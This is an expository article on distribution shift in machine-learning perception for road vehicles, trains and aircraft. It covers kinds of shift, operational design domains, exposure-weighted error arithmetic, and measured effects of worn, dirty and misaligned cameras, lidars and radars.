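# Sources of distribution shift in fielded safety-critical machine learning: aviation, rail and road vehicle perception

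## What approval testing assumes, and how conditions in service depart from it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in service. A distribution describes which values occur and how often, so it shifts when new values appear or when familiar ones become more or less common. This matters in transport because cars, trains and aircraft have begun to use learned models to interpret camera images and other sensor readings, and a wrong interpretation at speed can cause deaths.

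Engineers train a machine-learning model on labelled examples, test it on other examples, and use the results as evidence for approval. Approval is the decision, by a regulator or by the maker under a standard, that the system may enter service. The model is usually frozen after that, meaning that its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed, but the conditions its sensors observe keep changing.

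### What perception does in a car, a train and an aircraft

A perception component turns sensor readings into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how fast they are moving. Other software uses that description to plan a path and control the brakes and steering. The planner has little other information, so a perception error easily leads to a driving error. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from San Francisco in which a robotaxi's perception software misclassified the situation, the planner pulled the car over instead of keeping it stopped, and the car dragged a pedestrian across the street.

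Most of these systems combine cameras with lidar and radar. A camera focuses ambient light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells, and an image signal processor (ISP), which may be a chip or a program, turns the raw readings into the picture that the model receives. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light, but they depend on ambient light, and a single camera does not measure distance directly. Lidar supplies its own light by sending out laser pulses, and it times their return. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo after half a microsecond means the reflecting surface is 75 metres away. Many such echoes make up a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Radar works on the same principle with radio waves, which pass through rain and fog much better. It also measures speed, because a moving object changes the frequency of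 the echo, but it produces a coarser picture.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses all of these. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). When the company announced the start of fully autonomous driving with that system, it said that the cameras have built-in cleaning, short-range lidars add distances to the camera picture, and lidar and radar fill in where a camera's view is limited (Waymo, 2026). The announcement gives no figure for how much detection suffers when a camera's view is limited. The service is well past the trial stage. It reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report of roughly 4,000 cars in October.

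Rail is at an earlier stage. In the German research project AutomatedTrain, which ran until September 2026, a Siemens Mireo train drove itself from a siding to a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, at no more than 40 km/h. Its perception system monitored the track, compared what it detected with a digital map, and could trigger the horn or the brakes. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project also fitted obstacle detection to a commuter train in Stuttgart, but there the software ran in shadow mode, processing live sensor data on the real network without controlling anything. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* presents the work as groundwork for a later approval.

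The Swiss company Daedalean has developed a visual landing guidance system that finds the runway in camera images and calculates the aircraft's position relative to it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses this system and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing as test cases in its machine learning guidance, the *Concept Paper*. Such products are still close to the demonstration stage. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that developers were demonstrating cockpit systems in Cologne while the agency moved toward specific requirements for each domain of aviation.

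The route to approval differs by sector. In the United States a carmaker certifies its own vehicles against federal safety standards, and some states also require permits for driverless operation. In the European Union an authority must grant type approval before sale. Railways follow EN 50126, a standard that divides a system's life into phases from concept to decommissioning, and an independent assessor checks the work before an authority admits the train to the network. AutomatedTrain, with TÜV Süd as assessor, covered phases one to five, which end with the system's architecture and requirements. In aviation the authority certifies the design. EASA proposes to add "learning assurance" to its existing process. This is a set of planned actions meant to show that a trained model meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on. The *Concept Paper* covers only models frozen at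 the time of approval, and EASA does not yet treat it as definitive guidance.

### Why a test score needs matching data

All these routes rely on test scores. The two basic scores for an object detector are recall, the share of real objects that it detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are real objects. The miss rate is 100% minus recall. A detector attaches a confidence value to each detection, and engineers choose the cut-off below which the system discards it. A lower cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the cut-off, so for each class of object they plot precision against recall over all cut-offs and take the area under the curve. The mean of those areas over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100. It is useful for comparing detectors but rather hard to interpret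 in terms of safety, because a fall of five points could come from missed pedestrians, false detections of traffic cones, or boxes drawn too loosely around detected objects.

The same reasoning links any test score to performance in service. Testers draw n pairs (x, y) from some distribution P_test, where x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the right answer, and measure the share that the model gets wrong. As n grows, that share converges to the model's true error rate under P_test. Approval, however, depends on the error rate under P_field, the distribution in service. If P_test and P_field are the same, so are the two error rates, but if they differ, the test doesn't guarantee that the rates will agree. A larger test set does not help, because a million images of sunny motorways only give a more precise estimate of the error rate on sunny motorways.

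Developers often assume that training, test and service data are independent and identically distributed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Video frames from a single drive are not independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so 10,000 frames from one drive provide far less evidence than 10,000 separate tests.

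### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of an input x together with a right answer y. One can split it in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x, and p(x|y) is the probability of input x given answer y. Each standard kind of shift changes one factor and leaves the factor it is multiplied by unchanged.

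Covariate shift changes p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues' review gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but dark, low-contrast images go from rare to common. Blurred cameras, vibration from worn sensor mountings, and heavier rain or fog than the designers allowed for have similar effects. Although the correct answer has not changed, the sensor may have lost the information needed to reach it. If mud covers the part of the image where a cyclist would be, no model can recover the cyclist from that image.

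Label shift changes how often each class appears, p(y), but not what each class looks like, p(x|y). Suppose an obstacle detector on a train has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm on 1% of views of empty track. On a line where one view in 100 contains an obstacle, about 49% of its alarms are genuine. On a line where one view in 1,000 contains an obstacle, only about 9% are. Recall is still 95%, as in testing, but the supervisor in the control centre now gets about ten false alarms for every real one and may well stop paying attention to the alarms. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a wholly new class as label shift. In this extreme case, p(y) rises from zero, and a detector trained before electric scooters reached the streets has no category for them.

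Concept shift changes p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. For example, if a country lowers the default speed limit on unsigned town streets from 50 to 30 km/h, camera images of those streets look the same as before, but the correct limit is now 30. A system that still reads the limit as 50 is wrong, and testing against the old rule could not have exposed the error because 50 was the correct answer then.

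Real changes in operating conditions usually combine more than one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. They classify this as covariate shift, which fits the differences in appearance. But the example also involves concept shift, because British traffic keeps to the left, so an image of an oncoming car that would indicate danger in Ohio may show a car in its proper place in Britain.

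### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work, such as kinds of road, ranges of weather and light, speeds and regions. EASA distinguishes an operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, as aircraft makers already do less formally, from a more detailed ODD for the learned component. For a landing system, the operational domain might specify daylight approaches to paved runways, and the ODD would have to specify the height of the sun and the distance at which the runway must be visible in the image. Engineers use the ODD to decide which data to collect and, later, which incoming data to flag.

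Hodge and colleagues describe the ODD as a region within the space of everything that could happen, and the model as an imperfect copy of that region. In their example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never learn the sign if it appears in only a handful of training images. The model may also miss signs that had plenty of training images, because the training settings that gave the best overall score worked poorly for those signs.

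When a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the safety evidence no longer applies, and the vehicle should detect this and stop, slow down or hand over control. An operator can write a rule for such cases, such as a ban on driving in snow. Conditions can also shift within the ODD, for example when a vehicle does a larger share of its driving at night than the test set contained. This breaks no rule, and it is hard to imagine a rule that would prevent it. Because every condition is still on the approved list, the vehicle keeps operating, even though its error rate may be well above the one in the approval file.

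How an operator words the ODD also determines whether a change in service alters the ODD or falls within it. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five markets within about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Such an expansion changes an ODD defined by a map, but if the ODD lists road types and weather, the new streets may already fall within it, and only the mix of conditions changes.

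### Exposure and error

An ODD lists permitted conditions and normally leaves open how often each occurs. That second quantity is exposure, the share of operating time or distance that a vehicle spends in each condition. Together with the error rate in each condition it determines the overall error rate:

field error = sum over all conditions of (exposure to the condition × error rate in it)

The conditions must not overlap and must together cover all operation. For a miss rate, the weighted sum is accurate only if objects also appear equally often per mile in every condition. If they don't, each condition's weight should be its share of the objects encountered.

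A hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians on clear days, 4% in rain and 6% at night. The approval test set is 80% clear days, 10% rain and 10% night. In service, the vehicle drives 50% of its distance on clear days, 20% in rain and 30% at night. Later the detector's lens gets dirty, and the miss rate at night doubles to 12%.

| Condition | Miss rate | Approval mix | Approval result | Field mix | Field result | Field result, dirty lens |
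|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 80% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 4% | 10% | 0.4 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Night | 6% | 10% | 0.6 | 30% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Total | | | 1.8% | | 3.1% | 4.9% |

The miss rate rises from 1.8% to 3.1%, an increase of over 70%, even though the detector is no worse in any condition than it was at approval and the hardware is as new. The dirty lens then adds another 1.8 points. With the approval mix, the same lens would have added only 0.6 points, because so little of that mix was at night. The effects compound because a fault that shows up in harder conditions causes more misses when the fleet spends more time in those conditions.

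Detecting each part requires different evidence. An operator with good trip logs can calculate the effect of a new mix of conditions from the error rates already on file. As long as those rates hold, no mix of these conditions can push the clean-lens detector's error rate above 6%, because a weighted average cannot exceed its highest entry. Trip logs don't show the effect of the lens, so somebody has to measure the detector at night with a dirty lens.

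The arithmetic is only as reliable as the list of conditions. Night images in the test set may show lit city streets, while night driving in service may be on unlit country roads. The miss rate for night then rises and the detector appears to have got worse, although the sensor and model are the same and only the mix of roads within an overly broad category has changed. Splitting the category helps, but it leaves fewer test images in each part.

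An untested condition is worse, because there is no error rate to apply to its exposure. Suppose 5% of the distance in service is in snow, and the shares of the other conditions shrink in proportion. With a clean lens, those other conditions contribute 2.9 percentage points to the overall error rate. Snow adds between 0 and 5 points, so the total is between 2.9% and 7.9%, and the approval data cannot narrow that range.

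## Worn, damaged and dirty sensors

The example above, in which a dirty lens doubled the miss rate at night, was hypothetical. Measurements on real sensors are scarce, although vehicles often outlast the design life of their parts. The average light vehicle in the United States was 12.1 years old in 2021, while one supplier specifies a life of 10,000 hours or 10 years for some of its long-range radars. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures. The study, done for the US road safety agency NHTSA, included driving tests with deliberately damaged sensors.

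Wear and dirt cause only some sensor faults. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by root cause.

| Category | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ageing, damage or electrical failure inside the sensor | A laser diode that has lost power |
| Environmental | Something outside the sensor that blocks, scatters or adds to the signal | Mud on a lidar window |
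| Calibration | Drift in the sensor's optical properties or in its position on the vehicle | A radar that points slightly to one side |
| Software | Errors in the sensor's own firmware or image processor, before the learned model | A buffer overflow in the firmware |
| Synergistic | Several faults that interact | A weak laser behind a dirty window |

A scratch on a lens is a hardware fault and mud on the same lens is an environmental one, even if they scatter light in much the same way. The distinction matters for approval because the safety standard ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, while another, ISO 21448, covers parts that work as designed but cannot cope with the conditions.

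Possenti and colleagues also published a toolkit of 94 routines that add faults to recorded data at four levels of severity. An engineer can use it to see how a detector responds when a lidar loses a given share of its points. But the toolkit reproduces only the symptoms of faults, so it doesn't show how many points a real lidar loses in ten years.

### Camera: from the cover to the pixels

Light passes through a windscreen or plastic cover, the lens and a mosaic of colour filters before it reaches a camera's pixels. Stone pits and scratches in the cover scatter light and reduce image contrast, especially when the camera faces a low sun or oncoming headlights. Yellowed plastic absorbs blue light and shifts the colours. Plastic parts in the cabin give off vapours that leave a film on the inside of the windscreen, where the wipers can't reach.

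A particle inside the camera module can cast a shadow on the same pixels in every frame. Augustine et al. (2023) examine how this manufacturing defect affects object detection. Individual pixels can also fail and stay dark or bright, and a strong light source such as another vehicle's lidar can burn them out. A few dead pixels should have little effect on a detector that relies on shapes tens of pixels across. Loss of focus is more serious because it affects every object in the image.

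Heat and ageing can change the distance between the lens and the image sensor by a few hundredths of a millimetre. The lens gathers light into a cone that narrows to a point at the plane of best focus. If the image sensor sits a distance d from that plane, it cuts the cone where the cone still has some width:

blur diameter = d / f-number

At f/2, a common setting for a car camera, a focus shift of 50 micrometres spreads each point of the scene over 25 micrometres, or about 8 pixels if each pixel is 3 micrometres wide. The effect of this blur depends on how large the object appears in the image. Through a lens with a focal length of 6 mm, a person half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 20 m, 17 at 60 m and 10 at 100 m. The blur is a sixth of the person's width at 20 m, half at 60 m and most of it at 100 m.

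An experiment with a modified automotive camera gave results consistent with this arithmetic. In *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the camera so that they could move its image sensor relative to the lens. They photographed a static scene with people, bicycles and cars in steps from 100 m to 2 m away, using nine focus settings between +30 and −50 micrometres at each distance, and ran several pre-trained detectors on the images. Both large and small models performed well up to 40 m. At 60 m their performance was acceptable only with slight defocus. Beyond 60 m recall fell below 0.5, and at 100 m they detected one object or none. Distant objects are hard to detect even with a sharp lens, so the drop beyond 60 m reflects distance as well as blur.

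Precision stayed close to 1.0 throughout in several of the models, so almost all their errors were missed objects. These are worse for an operator than false alarms because they are harder to notice. A false alarm causes needless braking, which passengers feel and which appears in the logs. A missed pedestrian doesn't appear in the detector's output, so the operator may not learn of the error unless another sensor detects the person.

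Catching such a lens in a workshop would require a quick measure of sharpness that also predicts the detector's performance. The usual measure comes from the modulation transfer function (MTF), a curve showing how much contrast a lens preserves as stripes get finer. Engineers often set their requirement at a single point on the curve, half the Nyquist frequency, where a dark and a light stripe together span four pixels. This works if the curve falls steadily, but when the image is badly distorted the curve can dip and rise again, and one point then indicates little about the rest. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.54 between the single-point value and a neural network's performance, compared with 0.75 for a better indicator. It concludes that optical errors in cars are typically too large for a single-point requirement to be valid. The area under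 the whole curve remained a good guide to performance.

Public driving datasets are carefully labelled but do not include information on the image quality of the lenses that recorded them (*ARDÁN*, 2024). A developer who trains on such data does not know how sharp the training images were, and so cannot easily tell how much images from a worn lens differ from them.

### Lidar and radar: how lost power becomes lost range

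When a lidar's target is wider than the beam, the returning power falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range varies with the square root of the emitted power. A lidar whose laser diode has lost half its output therefore loses about 29% of its range. A dirty window that passes 71% of the light has the same effect, because the light crosses it on the way out and again on the way back, and 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half.

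At closer range, the lidar still returns points from the target, but they are fewer and fainter. A nearby car may then produce as few points as a distant car did in the training data. The car's shape, position and correct label are unchanged, so this is a covariate shift. According to Possenti and colleagues, faults in other parts have different effects: an ageing light detector adds spurious points, wear in a rotating scanner narrows the field of view or lowers the resolution, and faults in the timing electronics drop whole frames.

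Radar waves spread out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads again on the way back. The received power P therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance R:

P ∝ 1/R⁴, so maximum range ∝ (power)^(1/4)

Suppose tar or filler on a radar's cover weakens the signal by 3 decibels each way. Each crossing halves the power, so a quarter is left after two. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the power, and the fourth root of 0.25 is 0.71, so the range falls by about 29%. A radar that used to detect a car at 150 m now detects it at 106 m. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it detects a stationary car about 1.5 seconds later.

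Radar range varies with the fourth root of the signal-to-noise ratio, so small losses shorten it only slightly. An aftermarket bumper that Stowe and colleagues tested was 0.1 to 0.2 mm thicker than the original and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 decibel, which reduces range by only about 6%. Repairs can weaken the signal far more. Body filler contains talc, which absorbs water if left unpainted, and repairers sometimes back the filler with aluminium mesh. Radio waves pass poorly through holes smaller than their wavelength. The mesh in the study had holes of 3 to 4 mm, close to the 3.9 mm wavelength of a 77 GHz radar but far below the 12.5 mm of a 24 GHz one. The radar usually sits behind the bumper, so the owner can see neither the filler nor dirt on the inner side.

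### The NHTSA experiments on single sensors

Stowe and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute interviewed carmakers and suppliers in 2020 about the damage that worried them, then searched repair shops and junk yards for examples. The parts they found varied too little for an experiment, so they made their own by applying materials to flat plates that they could slide in front of any sensor. They deliberately included more severe damage than they had found on the collected parts.

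The first round of tests, with everything stationary, used extreme amounts of each treatment to find out which ones mattered. The researchers kept five for cameras and lidars: sandblasting (for pits and scratches), clear sealant (for tree sap), shellac, tinting, and the film that heated plastic gives off. They kept another five for radar: blacktop sealant, epoxy, epoxy reinforced with steel, filler with mesh, and spruce needles. They prepared each at low, medium and high severity, such as 1, 5 or 10 passes of sandblasting and 3, 6 or 12 coats of shellac. They also dropped the pedestrian as a target, because a clothed person returned so little laser light that it would have complicated the comparison. The later tests therefore measure how well worn sensors detect cars and lane markings, but not people.

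For the second round, the researchers mounted four lidars, four radars and two cameras on the roof of a Chevrolet Impala and drove it towards and past an identical car. In some runs both cars moved, and the distance between them shrank and grew. In others the test car weaved towards a parked car. Satellite positioning on both cars gave the true distance to within about 10 cm.

Heavy sandblasting had the largest effect on lidar. At 13 m, the most expensive unit returned 2,050 points from the target car through clear air and 62 through the sandblasted plate, and the mean intensity fell from 24.1 to 4.9. At the same distance, a cheaper solid-state lidar returned 495 points without sealant, 428 with a thin layer, 454 with a medium one and 303 with a thick one. The medium layer did less harm than the thin one, probably because sealant bends light more than it blocks it, so the exact shape of the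 surface matters as much as the thickness.

The radar results were even more erratic. On one 24 GHz radar, a medium layer of filler and mesh reduced the target's apparent reflectivity by about 12 decibels, a factor of 16, while a light covering of spruce needles raised it by about 14 decibels. Stowe and colleagues suggest that a covering can filter out the weak echoes and leave only the strongest, raising the average. Position errors changed less than signal strength did. In the camera tests, most materials left the maximum detection range unchanged, but in nine trials, shellac at every severity prevented the camera from detecting the car at all.

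These figures probably understate the harm. For the sensors that output raw points, the researchers used satellite positioning to identify the target car's points. A perception system in service doesn't have that position and must find the car among everything else, which is harder with 62 points than with 2,050.

### Three production cars with a degraded radar

The last round of tests used three production cars with the same plates mounted in front of their radar. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a soft dummy car. All three cars combined radar data with images from a camera behind the windscreen, and the camera's view stayed clear.

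Two of the cars warned the driver and braked in every trial. The third, Vehicle 1, lost both functions in 6 of 14 trials:

| Material in front of the radar | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Blacktop sealant | Worked | Lost | Lost |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Lost | Lost | Not run |
| Filler with mesh | Worked | Worked | Lost |
| Spruce needles | Worked | Worked | Lost |

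Plain epoxy up to 4.8 mm thick had no effect on Vehicle 1, but 1.6 mm of steel-reinforced epoxy disabled it. The result of 6 in 14 does not estimate the chance that an old car's brakes will fail to respond, because the researchers chose these materials for being the most disruptive. However, the test speed of 25 mph was low. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from 25 mph and about 36 m from 50 mph, so a radar that has lost a third of its range may still detect obstacles early enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

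The fault reports did not match the failures. Vehicles 2 and 3 braked every time, but Vehicle 3 reported a fault during the tests and Vehicle 2 never did. Vehicle 1, the one that stopped braking, displayed a warning only after the researchers had put the thickest steel-reinforced epoxy on its radar and repeated the test about three times over roughly 15 minutes. Several manufacturers had told the researchers that these are assistance systems, that the driver remains responsible, and that a system would switch itself off if it detected a degraded sensor. That design is reasonable if the driver promptly learns that the system is off. Fifteen minutes is a long time to drive without knowing that emergency braking has stopped working, and a driverless vehicle has no driver to take over.

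Vehicle 2's camera may well have compensated for its radar, as combining sensors is supposed to allow, but Possenti and colleagues note that such fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The owner of a car like Vehicle 2 could drive for years with one working sensor, until a low sun blinds the camera and leaves the car with none. Possenti and colleagues call this kind of interaction synergistic, and testing one fault at a time will not reveal it.

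Stowe and colleagues also covered the cameras of Vehicles 1 and 3 and tested lane-keeping functions. The results are hard to interpret because they ran each condition only once and Vehicle 1 missed the dashed left line about 60% of the time even with a clean camera. In Vehicle 3, twelve coats of shellac caused fewer errors than three or six, perhaps because the thicker layer happened to contain fewer air bubbles. The amount of material is evidently a poor basis for a severity scale.

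### Mud, cleaning and blockage alarms

Unlike wear, dirt comes and goes and can be cleaned off. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) describes a simulation of six street scenes, each rendered once with a clean lens and ten times with increasing amounts of mud. Detectors from six model families all did worse as the mud spread. The smallest versions degraded most, medium-sized versions degraded less, and larger versions were little more robust than the medium-sized ones.

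Mud near the centre of the image reduced performance more than the same area of mud elsewhere. This is probably because distant traffic on a straight road appears near the centre, where each vehicle is only a few pixels wide and a small splash can hide it completely. An alarm based on the percentage of the lens covered would therefore miss some of the worst cases. The study is a simulation, and real mud also dries, smears and lets some light through, so the ranking of models is probably more reliable than the size of the losses.

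Carmakers keep cameras clean mainly by mounting them behind the part of the windscreen that the wipers sweep. Wiping matters because a droplet acts as a small lens and distorts whatever lies behind it, as *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) shows for a single droplet in front of a pedestrian. Droplets of the sizes tested did not reduce the sharpness of a thermal camera, which records heat radiation. Cameras outside the wiped area need their own nozzles, air jets or heaters, like those on Waymo's robotaxis. Some cars have heating elements in the bumper to melt snow and ice in front of a forward radar, but heat does not remove tar or filler.

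Cleaning also depends on knowing that a sensor is dirty. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-monitoring module that checks for dirt, ice, fogging and image-sensor faults, and reports a measured accuracy of over 97%. The module's usefulness depends on how often the camera is blocked, for the same reason that false alarms swamped the train supervisor in the earlier example. If the module is right 97% of the time on both clean and blocked images, and 1% of images are blocked, about three in four of its alarms will be false. Requiring the alarm to persist over many frames helps but slows the response, which may partly explain why Vehicle 1 took so long. Water is also harder to recognise than dust, because it distorts the image but leaves it bright and detailed.

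### Whether accelerated ageing represents years of use

The experiments described so far measure the effects of sensor degradation, but not how often it occurs. Ageing tests have produced little damage. In *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime*, Alfuqara (2024) aged an automotive image sensor by thermal shock, switching it repeatedly between hot and cold, and measured detection confidence, image quality and the number of dead pixels. The ageing had a minimal effect, smaller than that of rain or fog, so there was no downward trend from which to predict the sensor's remaining life. Wan and colleagues put cameras through thermal cycling under LV124, an automotive test standard, and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, so they designed their monitor around dirt and sudden faults.

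The thermal results do not contradict the defocus experiment, in which Pandey and colleagues moved the image sensor mechanically. They showed how a shift of 50 micrometres would affect detection, but did not examine whether ageing produces such a shift. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work in which cameras did lose sharpness or calibration, so the thermal results may hold only for particular designs.

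How many years a thermal test represents depends on an assumption. Reliability engineers commonly use the Coffin–Manson relation, in which the number of temperature cycles a joint survives falls as a power of the temperature swing:

days of use per test cycle = (test swing / daily swing)^n

If the temperature swings by 125 °C in each test cycle and by 25 °C a day in a parked car, then with an exponent of n = 2 each test cycle represents 25 days, and 500 cycles represent 34 years. With n = 1.5, the same 500 cycles represent only 15 years. The exponent differs between materials, and engineers estimate it by testing parts until they fail, so they cannot get it from a test in which nothing fails.

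A larger objection is that the relation covers only one cause of ageing, the strain that temperature cycling puts on solder and glue. It leaves out gravel hitting the cover, years of ultraviolet light on plastic, and body-shop repairs that back the bumper with mesh. Fleck, May and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, had already argued that degradation in the field goes well beyond what the standard stress tests cover, and that its effect on AI processing was a gap in validation. Good results from thermal tests are evidence that the electronics and mountings inside a camera last. They provide very little evidence about its cover, where the NHTSA experiments suggest much of the trouble occurs.

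The exposure formula from the previous section applies here, with states of wear in place of weather. Suppose a detector misses 2% of objects with a sensor in good condition and 20% with a badly worn one. If 1% of the fleet has badly worn sensors, the overall miss rate is about 2.2%, and if 10% does, it is 3.8%. A maker can measure the 2% and the 20% before approval by driving with prepared plates, as Stowe and colleagues did. But the share of vehicles with worn sensors depends on owners, repairers and roads, and only inspections of vehicles in service can establish it.

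### Trains and aircraft

All the measurements above come from road vehicles and their components. The same optics and radar equation apply to trains and aircraft, but the distances differ. A train braking from 120 km/h at 0.8 m/s² needs about 690 m to stop, so its cameras must resolve obstacles far beyond the 100 m at which the blurred car camera had already failed. This requires longer lenses, for which the road experiments provide no figures.

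Possenti and colleagues cite a model by Ridder and Narayanan of an airborne radar whose amplifiers lose gain and whose antenna elements fail one by one. Such an antenna combines the signals of many small elements. If each has its own transmitter, the signal-to-noise ratio varies with the cube of the number still working, because every lost element reduces the power sent, the focus of the outgoing beam and the area that collects the echo. With 10% of the elements dead, the ratio falls to 73% of its original value and, by the fourth-root rule, the range falls to 92%. The radar could therefore work nearly as well as before, which is good for reliability but makes the decline easy to overlook.

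## Sensors that move out of alignment or calibration

A clean, undamaged sensor can still point half a degree away from where the software assumes it points. The image then looks normal, but the positions the software calculates from it are wrong.

### How stored numbers place an object

Calibration gives the software measurements of each sensor. Intrinsic calibration covers the sensor's optics, such as a camera's focal length and the pixel at the centre of its view. Extrinsic calibration gives the sensor's position on the vehicle as three numbers and its orientation as three angles: roll (tilting sideways), pitch (tilting up or down) and yaw (turning left or right).

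To combine a lidar with a camera, the software takes each lidar point p, converts it to the camera's frame of reference with a rotation R and a shift t, and calculates the image column where the point should appear:

(X, Y, Z) = R·p + t

column = f · X/Z + c

Z is the distance ahead of the camera, X the distance to the side, f the focal length in pixels and c the central column. A similar formula gives the row. A fusion model then combines the colours around that pixel with the distance that the lidar measured. The planner needs a second conversion, from the sensor's frame to the vehicle's, and an error can affect just one of the two conversions. If a bracket bends, R and t no longer match the hardware, but the software keeps using them.

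The kind of shift depends on the model's inputs. If a bent bracket causes a fusion model to receive lidar points matched to the wrong pixels, this is covariate shift, because such inputs were rare or absent in training. When its camera is knocked out of alignment, a camera-only model that outputs positions relative to the car still receives ordinary images, but the correct position for a given image has changed. That fits the definition of concept shift, even though no rule or road sign has changed.

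### What half a degree does

sideways error = distance × tan(yaw error)

For a yaw error of 0.5 degrees, the table shows the sideways error and how much an object's lidar and camera outlines still overlap. The overlap is the width the outlines share divided by the total width they cover.

| Distance | Sideways error | Overlap for a car 1.8 m wide | Overlap for a person 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
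| 20 m | 0.17 m | 82% | 48% |
| 60 m | 0.52 m | 55% | 0% |
| 100 m | 0.87 m | 35% | 0% |

A car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of free space on each side. If a sensor is misaligned horizontally by half a degree, a car 100 m away appears with its edge on the lane marking, and at one degree its centre appears there. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes how, on a motorway, the software may place a car from its own lane in the neighbouring lane and fail to react to it, or place a neighbouring car in its own lane and brake unnecessarily.

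Some fusion software pairs a camera detection with a lidar detection only if their outlines overlap enough. With a threshold of 50%, it still pairs the detections of the car at 60 m, but not those of the car at 100 m or of the person even at 20 m. When pairing fails, the software treats one object as two, each detected by only one sensor, and may track both or discard both.

Pitch errors can be worse for a camera that judges distance from the point where an object touches the road. From a camera 1.4 m above the road, a car's wheels at 60 m appear 1.34 degrees below the horizon. If the stored pitch is wrong by half a degree, the calculated distance is 96 m or 44 m, depending on the direction of the error. A heavy load in the boot can have the same effect by tilting the car.

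### Detectors under injected errors

Engineers can test a detector's sensitivity to misalignment with little effort by rotating recorded point clouds by a known angle. Tahiraj and colleagues compared four camera-lidar detectors from the leaderboard of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They created the same relative yaw error of 3 degrees in two ways, by rotating the lidar or by rotating the camera in the opposite direction. The detectors lost much of their performance when the lidar was rotated but very little when the camera was rotated.

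Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The benchmark accepts a detection only if its centre lies within a set distance of the true position, between 0.5 and 4 m, and a lidar error of 3 degrees displaces a car at 40 m by 2.1 m. The benchmark may therefore reject a detection even when the detector has recognised the car correctly. A misaligned camera lowers the score only slightly, but it can still cause harm, because lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light and returns few points from a distant pedestrian.

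Developers have tried to make detectors less sensitive to such errors, and *NCGR* (2026), which studies camera-based detection when each camera drifts separately, reviews several approaches. Lift-Splat-Shoot is trained with deliberately wrong extrinsic values so that it relies less on exact ones. Other detectors, such as CFT, use no calibration values and learn the mapping from image to road positions directly. Wrong stored values therefore don't affect them, but the learned mapping still reflects the camera positions in the training data, so a camera that physically moves should still cause errors.

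### Vibration, knocks and heat

According to Possenti and colleagues, calibration faults develop gradually through ageing or vibration and abruptly through a shock or a repair. They add that fusion software cannot solve the problem by giving the worse sensor less weight, because each sensor still appears to work correctly on its own. Bobaru, Nafornita and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions to Unsupervised Online Misalignment Detection and Bumper Error Compensation*, list the bumper in front of a radar, age, accidents, vibration and mounting tolerances as influences on the angles the radar measures. Some error is present from the start because no factory mounts a radar perfectly. Burza (2024), in *Overview of Radar Alignment Methods and Analysis of Radar Misalignment’s Impact*, adds that a misaligned radar can receive less power from its target and disrupt the software that tracks objects.

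Heat changes the calibration even of unworn sensors, because their lenses, mirrors and housings expand. *Assessing the Influence of Temperature Changes on the Geometric Stability* reports that as smartphone cameras warmed up over 25 minutes, the centre of the image shifted further and the effective focal length increased. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), a lidar was placed 1.45 m from a white wall for an hour, and its distance readings drifted as it warmed up, probably because a mirror deformed.

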